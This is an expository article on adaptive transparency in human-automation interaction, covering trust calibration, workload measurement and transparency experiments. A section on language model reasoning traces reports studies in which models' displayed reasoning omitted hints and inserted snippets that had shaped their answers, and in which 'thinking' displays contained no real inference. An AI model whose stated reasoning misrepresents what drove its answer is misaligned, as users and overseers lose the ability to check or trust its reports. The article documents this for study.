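# Adapting a system's transparency to its user's estimated trust and workload

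## Trust, reliance, workload and the feedback loop

Adaptive transparency is a design approach in which an automated system changes, during use, how much of its evidence, reasoning, plans and uncertainty it shows. The system bases each change on continually updated estimates of the user's trust in it and their workload, neither of which it can observe directly. The approach comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, and researchers have tried versions of it with simulated search robots, driving simulators and chatbots.

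*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a mission in which a person has to search fifteen buildings as fast as possible, some of which hold gunmen. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour means an injury and 20 seconds of recovery. A robot surveys each building first and recommends which armour to wear, and the person must decide whether to believe it. The robot is right 70% of the time, but the person does not know that figure. Its report always gives its finding (gunmen or no gunmen) and its recommendation. The report can also include a bar showing how dangerous the building is according to the sensors, or the bar and seven thermal images from inside.

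### An attitude and an act

Akash and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand a system's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Experimenters usually turn this into a few displays, like the robot's three, that show increasing amounts of information. A transparency level is how much the system shows at a given moment. The extra information at a higher level is useful only if the person can interpret it, so seven thermal images are of little use to someone who cannot read them.

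Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the observable act of accepting the advice or leaving the machine in control. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

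A machine can observe a user's actions but not the reasons for them. For example, a cautious searcher might wear heavy armour into every building regardless of what the robot recommends. Because the robot recommends heavy armour about half the time, the searcher's choice matches its recommendation about half the time, even though the searcher neither believed nor disbelieved it. A system that infers trust directly from agreement will record the searcher's trust as rising and falling.

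In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms misuse, for over-relying on automation, and disuse, for rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

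Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats trust as a property of the user, trustworthiness as a property of the system, and calibration as a relation between them. The right level of trust therefore depends on how reliable the system is, and a designer who sees trust rise on a questionnaire can't judge whether it is calibrated without comparing it with the system's performance.

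Lee and See want trust to do more than match a system's capability on average. It should also have resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and temporal specificity, so that trust follows the system's reliability from moment to moment. If the robot is right at 70 percent of doors, a searcher who trusts it "70 percent" at every door is well calibrated on average but can't tell which doors it got wrong.

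For that reason researchers increasingly count errors case by case, separating over-reliance (accepting the system when it is wrong) from under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and could consult two AI models. On average, they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, because the team took the agreement as confirmation and passed over the other AI's correct advice.

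Over-reliance is typically unintentional, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). People mostly do not know they are doing it, so asking users whether they rely too much is unlikely to show whether they do.

### Workload

Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person, but the term has no agreed definition beyond that. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 500 publications and found many working definitions based on different theories. They say the main reason to measure workload is to quantify how mentally demanding a task is and so predict how the operator and the system will respond.

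Workload measures are of three kinds: self-report, task performance and physiological signals such as heart or brain activity. Longo and colleagues found that researchers rarely use all three together. The usual self-report measure is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. It is of little use to a system that must adapt during the task, because users can't keep stopping to fill it in, so adaptive systems use substitutes such as response time or gaze direction. These are noisy, since a slow answer may come from someone who is overloaded, being careful or looking away from the screen.

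### Advice and action

The armour robot is a decision aid. It makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until the person chooses. A car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while the driver supervises is action automation, which acts unless the person intervenes. Human factors researchers often say that a user "complies" with a decision aid and "relies" on action automation. Both are forms of reliance, but the system observes them differently. A decision aid gets a response to every recommendation and can measure how long it took. With action automation, the main sign of reliance is that the driver does nothing, which can also mean the driver has stopped paying attention.

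The drawbacks of showing more information also differ between driving and decision aids. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) observe in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* that more transparency was usually better in earlier work with decision aids. A driver, though, has to watch the road continuously and may need to take over at short notice, and a display that overloads the driver delays the takeover.

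### Once round the loop

Suppose the robot recommends light armour at the fourth building. The person hesitates, then puts on heavy armour. The system observes a disagreement and a long response time.

The system then estimates the user's trust and workload as probabilities, because neither observation is conclusive. In the approach that Akash and colleagues use for both the robot and the car, these probabilities are the "belief" of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the relevant state can't be observed directly. The disagreement shifts the belief towards low trust, and the delay shifts it towards high workload. How far each shifts it depends on what the model has learned from earlier users.

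Then the system has to set its estimate of trust against its own reliability. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot testbed that does this openly. It computes a score H for the user's trust and a score M for the machine's trustworthiness, each between 0 and 1, and takes the difference:

Δ = H − M

The testbed classes the user as over-trusting if Δ is above a threshold τ, under-trusting if Δ is below −τ, and calibrated if it is anywhere in between. A smaller τ makes the system quicker to act, which suits riskier settings. The armour robot's controller accounts for the robot's reliability through the rewards and penalties for right and wrong decisions, rather than through an explicit subtraction, and looks for the display with the best expected result.

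Finally, the system chooses what to show at the fifth building. The sensor bar might persuade a person who doubts a sound recommendation. Someone about to follow a risky one might use the thermal images to catch a mistake in it, and someone who is already struggling might do best with less on the screen. The person responds to the display, and the system observes again.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their testbed compares estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. It never observes the user's actual trust or the system's actual trustworthiness on the task at hand, so the loop can be no more accurate than those estimates. They ran it through 144 logged steps in fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and legal tasks, and found a weakness in the trustworthiness estimate. It started from a general benchmark score, with no evidence about the particular task, so a user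 who rightly distrusted the chatbot on an obscure legal question could look under-trusting.

A system without the feedback loop has fixed transparency, which stays at the same level throughout, while a system with the loop has adaptive transparency. With adaptable transparency, the user changes the level, perhaps by pressing a button for more detail. The terms come from research on automation generally. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) uses "adaptive" when the system initiates the change and "adaptable" when the person does. It takes experiments to tell which of them serves people better.

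### Why not pick one good level

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues against efforts that only raise trust, since too much trust exposes people to danger and too little leads them to abandon useful tools. Akash and colleagues likewise state in the driving study that they want to align trust with reliability rather than maximise it. A designer who wanted only to raise trust could show high confidence on the display and hide evidence of the machine's mistakes.

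Calibrated trust is only a means to the designer's final goal of good decisions made quickly, as the armour mission shows. Half the buildings hold gunmen. When the robot, which is right 70% of the time, reports an empty building, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen inside. The expected time with light armour is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, against 7 with heavy. So a person who knows exactly how reliable the robot is, and has nothing else to go on, should wear heavy armour every time, and the recommendation is no use to them. Light armour is the better choice only when the chance of gunmen is below one in five. To establish that, the person needs further evidence about the particular building, which the thermal images can supply. Such information can improve decisions even where it leaves the user's overall opinion of the robot unchanged.

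Showing too little can hide how doubtful a recommendation is. A bare report of "no gunmen" looks the same whether the sensor reading was close to zero or just under the alarm threshold, so the user cannot tell a safe recommendation from a doubtful one. But studying the images at fifteen buildings in a row takes time, and Akash and colleagues cite earlier findings that too much detail can distract people from what is critical, or lower their trust when they cannot interpret it. Wider research also does not suggest that designers can count on an intervention to help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and coded seven as showing a positive effect of the intervention, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect.

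The argument for adapting depends on this trade-off. If extra information had no drawbacks, a designer could show everything all the time, without estimating trust or workload. If one middling level of transparency suited nearly every user at nearly every moment, a fixed display would work as well and be far simpler. Adaptation is worthwhile only where the best level varies and the system can detect often enough whether to show more or less. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) compares a system whose adaptations don't suit the situation to a poorly trained assistant who hinders more than helps. Its example is a pilot with a failed engine who gets weather updates instead of the nearest emergency landing sites.

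### From moving tasks to changing the display

The idea of a machine that adjusts to its operator is much older than the idea of adjusting what it shows. After the Second World War, human factors engineers mostly divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage, using lists of what each does better, such as Paul Fitts's famous list of 1951. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the alternative, changing the division during use, back to the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. By the late 1980s several researchers were proposing that the division should shift as the demands on the operator rose and fell, which they called adaptive automation. The US Navy then funded a programme on "intelligent cockpits" that began to provide the experiments the idea had lacked, and the research that followed found that adaptive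 automation could at least partly relieve uneven workload, complacency and loss of situation awareness.

In aviation this meant passing tasks between pilot and machine. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003), a NASA memorandum, quotes the criteria that William Rouse set out in 1988. Help should increase when performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and the machine will probably have to start the change, because the person who needs help is too busy to ask for it. That remains the main argument for adaptive over adaptable designs. Rouse also wanted the interaction to become more streamlined as demands rose, which is a step towards adapting the display. Research on passing tasks continues with *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021), which describes an artificial crew member for military helicopters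 that takes on more or less of the work according to the crew's workload.

In 2012, Feigh and colleagues distinguished four things a system can adapt: who does a task, when it happens, how the system interacts with the user, and what content it presents, including the level of detail. Earlier frameworks had dealt mainly with who does the task. Adaptive transparency is a form of content adaptation, as is a car's map zooming out at motorway speed.

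Akash, Jain and Misu give a practical reason for adapting the information a system shows rather than its physical behaviour. A machine that adapts its actions to the user's trust, as a table-clearing robot built by Chen and colleagues did in 2018, must remain safe under every variation, which is difficult to guarantee in a car. Changing only the information leaves the steering and braking as the engineers tested them. The display can still affect the car's path if something on it makes the driver grab the wheel.

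## What a system can show more or less of

A controller could treat the armour robot's three displays as low, medium and high transparency, although a sensor bar and a photograph are useful for different things. What the controller can achieve depends on what its designers put into each level.

### The SAT model

Designers of military systems often start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It borrows from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The SAT model sorts what a machine can show into three corresponding levels:

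- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the machine took into account.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, such as the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The report's examples mostly concern an operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles. At level 1, a prototype control interface draws a proposed route on the map as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. Level 2 matters when the software picks a vehicle that is not the nearest. One design gives the largest icons to the vehicles that could arrive soonest and uses opacity to show how well each vehicle's equipment suits the mission, so the operator can see that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. For level 3, the map can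 show a margin around each projected path that is wider where the vehicle may stray from it.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say their own levels need not, calling them "simply different aspects". An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning. The numbers therefore label kinds of information, although experimenters usually combine the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 alone with levels 1 and 2, or with all three.

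Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a clear view of an unreliable machine should lower it. They also cite a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues. Colours and symbols showing the uncertainty in each aircraft's speed and heading improved people's judgements, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy further.

### Different kinds of evidence

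Suppose the robot recommends light armour at a building where a gunman is hiding. The sensor bar can show that the reading was borderline, which the recommendation alone does not. But the bar comes from the same sensors as the recommendation, so if they missed the gunman, the bar will be low too. A thermal image lets the searcher look for the gunman directly and perhaps find what the robot missed.

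A car can outline the pedestrians its software has detected, so a driver who sees one without an outline can tell that the software missed them. A confidence score estimates how likely the advice is to be right, but a user can check the score only over many occasions. A written rationale gives reasons, which a user who knows the facts can check against them.

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to the thermal images is the source material behind an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) briefly reviews earlier experiments and notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the cited source gives weak support. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lists each claim in a language model's answer about research papers alongside the evidence for it. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with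 an ordinary interface, but relied on it about as much. Several edited little because they were short of time, which may be why lower trust did not reduce reliance.

### Advice on unmanned vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared a full SAT display with a minimal one and tested confidence labels alongside them. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds in each to choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, on how much each factor counted in that mission, and on route conditions such as rain. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time.

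Every student used each display for 100 missions. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor, by enlarging some rows of a table. The high-transparency display also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and added bar graphs of its calculation, with a symbol for each condition included. Students could catch mistakes by comparing these graphs with the map. For example, if the Recommender had left rain on the route out of its calculation, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph. The experimenters also put harmless errors into 10% of the missions where the advice was right, so that students could not succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

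With the high-transparency display, students accepted correct advice much more often, made correct decisions faster, and reported lower workload. But they rejected incorrect advice no more often, even though the graphs contained the information they needed to catch it. Students therefore became more accurate overall, but also more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Because the high-transparency display introduced levels 2 and 3 together, the experiment can't show whether the reasoning or the projections helped.

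About half the students also saw a label with each piece of advice. They had learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Students who saw the labels did no better on any measure than those who did not.

The students did pay attention to the confidence labels. When the Recommender was labelled only somewhat confident, they took longer and accepted less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The two labels appeared about equally often, so the extra caution on one set of missions roughly cancelled the extra acceptance on the other.

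The labels may have been of so little use because, at 60%, Plan A is still the better choice for someone with no other information, so neither label is a sufficient reason to reject the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Confidence information helped those pilots resist bad advice, but the low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Some pilots rejected it every time, including when it was right.

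### Wording and numbers for uncertainty

The 2014 SAT report placed uncertainty within level 3, but later experiments added it separately. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments in which Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) told operators about uncertainty in the surroundings, for example that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unclear. In some cases, this led operators to accept correct advice more often. Unlike a label such as "somewhat confident", a message about fog shows the user which part of the calculation needs checking.

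The format of a probability also affects how people read it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities, but concede that researchers have not settled on a best method.

Language models convey much of their uncertainty through wording. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to check facts with a model that gave its reasons. Expressions of certainty raised people's trust and made them more likely to take the model's advice, and expressions of uncertainty did the opposite. Changing the wording can therefore change how much people rely on the model, but it improves their decisions only if the model sounds unsure when it is more likely to be wrong.

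An AI's confidence score can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel*, when the humans and an AI disagreed, picking the answer by the AI's confidence score did little better than chance. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

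Standing warnings are cruder still. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with more specific warnings about using chatbots for health information. The specific warnings generally made people less comfortable relying on a chatbot instead of ordinary search, most consistently for medical questions. Explaining the mechanism behind the risk had no significant effect. Because such a warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, it can lower trust but can't give it the resolution that Lee and See wanted.

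### A language model's displayed reasoning

Many language models generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A displayed trace resembles level 2 of the SAT model. But the Recommender's graphs contained the actual numbers behind its advice, whereas a chatbot's user may see only a rewritten version of the trace. Even the original trace may omit what determined the answer.

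OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries rather than the raw reasoning traces, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Some open models, such as DeepSeek R1, show the full text. Other displays of "thinking" contain no inference. Commercial chatbots increasingly display statements of intent, such as an aim to be supportive, according to *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026). The study varied these displays but generated the chatbot's advice in the same way each time. Participants saw the chatbot as warmer when the display stressed emotional support, and as more competent when it stressed expertise.

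The original trace may not reflect the model's decision. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by adding something meant to influence the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) put hints into questions in more than 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned the hints, though the models acknowledged them when asked directly. A user who checks a trace for reasons to doubt the answer will not learn about a hint that the trace omits.

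*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted artificial snippets of reasoning into models' traces. The snippets affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge their influence. The paper also cites earlier findings that models sometimes ignore their own written reasoning, or correct an error in it without mentioning the correction. A trace can therefore contain a mistake that had no effect on the answer, and a user who spots it may reject a correct answer.

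### Reasoning shown, collapsed or hidden

Showing some reasoning makes people agree with a model more, but showing a lot may add little. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers and received advice from an AI. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of argument for the recommendation, and one saw three. In the second half, participants also had a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one. Both versions also reduced how much participants benefited from the extra rating.

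In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those used in law school admissions. Those who saw only the AI's answer solved 6.18 on average, compared with 6.11 for those who also saw a summary of its reasoning and 5.46 for those who saw a full trace. People shown the summary reported more trust than those shown only the answer, but they didn't solve more problems.

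The poor score for full traces is harder to interpret. The group that saw them used a different model, because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries. This group also had to press a button after the trace to see the answer. The experimenters chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but the difference between the groups could still come from the style of the traces or the button rather than the amount of text.

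Chat interfaces often collapse the reasoning into a drop-down that the user can open. Fernandes and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but Sun and colleagues compared reasoning that appeared immediately, after a delay or on demand. They found no significant difference in trust or in how often people took the advice, though with 68 participants they could easily have missed a small difference. In interviews for *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which tested a tool for viewing and editing a model's reasoning as a tree, one participant called seeing the reasoning very important, while others did not consider it necessary.

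The content of an explanation can matter more than its length. Palod and colleagues showed people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw one kind of display and judged whether each answer was correct.

| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
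| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Only the display with arguments on both sides brought acceptance of wrong answers below 50%. But only 25 people saw each display, and each judged just four correct and four wrong answers, so a seven-point gap between two displays could easily be due to chance.

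Asking users which format they prefer does not reliably show which one best helps them find errors, either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning and showed it to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the error 95.5% of the time, against 57.1% when the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The plan format also led to more false alarms on sound reasoning, 19.2% against 7.7%. Yet 13 people preferred the plan format overall, and 11 preferred the plain one. Some of the gap in finding errors may come from differences in wording and length between the formats.

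### What this means for a controller

Storing transparency as a single number assumes that each increase moves the user in a consistent direction. Confidence labels violate that assumption, because "90%" and "60%" give the same amount of information but have opposite effects on reliance. A controller that learned only the average effect of switching the labels on, from students like those Tatasciore and colleagues tested, would treat the labels as having no effect. The controller also needs to account for the confidence value each label will show.

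The hiring experiment suggests a different problem with varying only the length of the reasoning. If brief and extensive reasoning have the same effect on agreement, a controller with settings for none, brief and extensive effectively has only two settings. A scale of length also doesn't distinguish arguments for a chatbot's answer from arguments against it. If a user already trusts the chatbot too much, a longer argument for its answer could make matters worse, while an argument against it might help.

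A POMDP can treat each display as a separate option instead of a point on an ordered scale. Each display then has its own estimated effects on trust and workload, which can depend on what the display contains. But this takes a lot of data, because the designer has to observe people using every display the controller may choose. Four elements that can be switched on or off independently already make sixteen possible displays.

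## What extra information costs in workload and time

Adapting a display to workload makes sense only if the display affects workload. Most experiments that compared fixed levels of transparency on the same task found no rise in reported workload with more transparency, though in some, people took longer. These results contradict the usual assumption that more information always adds work because there is more to read.

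### How researchers measure workload

With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and success, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Hart and Staveland developed the index for pilots of automated aircraft and published it in 1988. In their version, people also weighted the six ratings by comparing them in pairs. Researchers later found that the weights made little difference, and they now recommend a plain average.

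Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe several problems with the questionnaire. A single score doesn't separate peak load from average load, so a display that overloads someone for five seconds of an otherwise quiet minute may score no worse than one that is mildly tiring throughout. Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal changes in workload. People also score above zero when they do nothing. Two groups who only had to wait averaged 12 and 14.8.

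Experimenters who want a finer record of workload ask for ratings more often. In the experiment with the Recommender, Tatasciore and colleagues had students rate their workload from 1 to 10 after each of the 200 missions, with five seconds to answer.

Other measures of workload don't require asking people questions. Response time is the easiest to record. Experimenters can also add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and treat mistakes on it as a sign that the main task is using up people's attention. Mental effort also widens the pupils and changes the heart's rhythm. But pupils shrink when a screen gets brighter, so a system that adapts by changing its display can affect pupil size regardless of workload.

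Workload measures often disagree. Babaei and colleagues describe earlier findings that each measure responds when a task gets harder, but the measures don't rise and fall together. One explanation is Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that people have several limited pools of attention. Reading a message while driving is hard because both tasks use vision, whereas listening to it interferes less. A measure sensitive to one pool may therefore miss a load on another.

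Operators can also compensate by trying harder, which keeps their speed and accuracy the same while their effort rises. Performance can in turn affect perceived workload, because doing badly makes a task feel more demanding. Some researchers conclude that "workload" is only a name for whatever a particular scale measures. Even if that goes too far, a finding of "no effect on workload" can only mean no effect on the measure the experimenters used.

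A rise in workload isn't always harmful. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a review of systems that adapt displays to mental state, people perform best at moderate workload and make more errors when bored or overloaded. A little extra information might help someone who has been watching an uneventful screen for an hour.

### What the reviews found

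*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a report for the Australian defence department, reviews five studies of people working with simulated military vehicles, robots or soldier teams. Three of the studies measured workload with the NASA-TLX, and none of them found that transparency changed the scores. Response time stayed the same in two of the three studies that measured it. The third study included two experiments, and in one of them people spent longer at each checkpoint on a route when the display included the software's reasoning.

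*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and concluded that transparency could improve performance and situation awareness without adding workload. The conclusion covers people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise its work, but not those who only monitor it. Results also varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

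Both reviews are narrative and compare conclusions without pooling the data. An experiment with a few dozen people can easily miss a modest increase in workload, so a string of non-significant results doesn't show that there was no increase. The reviews do rule out an increase so large and consistent that almost any experiment would detect it.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) statistically pooled effect sizes from 81 studies. Short (2026) gives its main results in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-advised. On the usual scale for standardised effects, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, transparency raised trust by 0.81 and reliance by 0.45, and cut the error rate by 0.99. Errors fell by 1.02 in routine use but by only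 0.44 when the automation failed, so transparency helped less when people most needed it. Short gives no figure for workload, but Tatasciore and colleagues cite the meta-analysis, along with narrative reviews, as showing that transparency did not increase workload or decision time.

Even the benefit to performance is disputed. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, applied stricter criteria and found 46 eligible experiments. Only some were similar enough to combine, and a pooled analysis of ten did not show that transparency improves performance on average. Ten studies are too few to show that it has no effect, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias or pooled the results of the 24 experiments that measured workload.

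Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model. They saw the weight the model gave to each feature, its decision rules, or both. The results did not support the belief that showing a rationale improves reliance, trust, performance or workload.

### Overload without a rise in workload

Bhaskara warned that too much information may overwhelm operators. The workload scores in the report were flat, so the evidence for the warning comes from performance. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They understood what the robot was doing better when they could see its predicted outcomes, but the improvement was no longer significant when the display also showed the robot's uncertainty. In a 2015 route-planning experiment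 by Wright and colleagues, people who saw predictions as well as reasoning used more fuel than people who saw only the reasoning.

Another experiment by Wright's group suggests that the amount of extra information isn't the only problem. An agent recommended routes for a convoy, and people were less likely to accept its bad advice when it gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. Adding one short line with the age of the fog report removed that benefit. The line took little effort to read, but people had to work out whether an hour-old report still mattered. Wright and colleagues thought the added line made the situation ambiguous.

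Extra information about uncertainty can also be worth including. When Mercado and colleagues added it to an agent's reasoning, people correctly rejected bad advice 81% of the time, up from 67%, with no significant change in workload or response time. A controller that monitored only for high workload could not have distinguished the unhelpful addition in Selkowitz's experiment from the helpful one in Mercado's, because it would have detected nothing in either.

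### Stowers and colleagues: better but slower

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, found a cost in time with no significant cost in reported workload. Their participants defended a simulated military base with a team of different unmanned vehicles, and a software agent proposed plans for them to accept or reject. The experiment compared three displays:

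- a map with the vehicles' locations and the proposed routes
- the map and an explanation of the agent's reasoning
- the map, the reasoning and the uncertainties in the plans

Bhaskara describes examples of such messages from an earlier experiment by Stowers and colleagues. The agent's reasoning might be that one vehicle was the fastest and another could avoid pedestrians. An uncertainty message stated that the length of a search was unknown and that the agent was assuming it would be short.

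People performed better and their trust was better calibrated with the more transparent displays. They did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues attribute this delay, which they call small, to the time it takes to process more information.

Later papers sometimes omit this detail. Tatasciore and colleagues list the experiment among those that found more accurate use of automation "without costs to decision time or perceived workload", which is correct about workload but not about time.

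The two results are compatible, since reading a few more sentences can take several seconds without being difficult. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in 34 professional ship navigators, who interpreted displays from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. When the displays showed the system's reasoning, the navigators' workload did not rise, but they took longer to understand the situation.

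### When the extra information saves work

In other experiments, people with more information were faster. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the Recommender's graphs increased speed by about 0.4 standard deviations among students who saw no confidence labels, and reduced workload slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations or less. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment with a similar task, also found faster correct decisions and lower workload.

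These tasks required people to work something out whether or not the display helped. The Recommender's graphs showed results that were already calculated, so reading them could replace part of the work. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people could check the automation's advice with a calculator. With more transparency, they checked less and no longer took extra time over high-risk missions. Less checking could be a sign of complacency, but here accuracy stayed the same, as did workload.

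Whether a display saves time therefore depends on what the user would have done without it. Suppose a graph takes 4 seconds to read and spares the user 10 seconds of checking. Someone who would have checked saves 6 seconds, while someone who would have accepted the advice without checking loses 4. Across a group, the graph saves time if more than 40% would have checked. If the people who check are mostly those who distrust the advice, the graph speeds them up and slows down those who trust it. An adaptive system could use this difference, which an average over both groups would not show.

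A recommendation also changes how people use the information shown with it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people more or less information about the vehicles, with or without a recommended choice. More information made decisions faster and lowered reported workload. People seemed to study the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one.

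### When it gets in the way

Extra information is less useful when the main task already fills the user's memory. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people tried to work out which of several ships was hostile and how it was behaving, while remembering how the ships had responded to earlier moves. Response times showed that they processed the automation's reasoning, but the reasoning did not make them more accurate. The paper suggests that reading it may have competed with remembering the moves. It may also have been redundant, because people who had picked the right ship already identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time.

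The vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues had no second task of this kind. They acknowledge that controlling real vehicles involves more information and more multitasking, so greater transparency may increase workload or take more time for an operator who is also answering a radio, even though it did not in the laboratory.

The format of the information also affects workload and time. *Transparent Automated Advice* attributes the faster decisions and lower workload it found to its use of icons and graphs, where earlier experiments mostly used text. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four kinds of explanation for people sorting through cybersecurity alerts. Plain-language explanations led to the fastest decisions. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the system to change its verdict, improved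 accuracy but took longer. They also led to the highest workload scores on the NASA-TLX, partly because users had to move sliders to explore them. A hybrid format led to significantly lower workload scores than counterfactuals alone.

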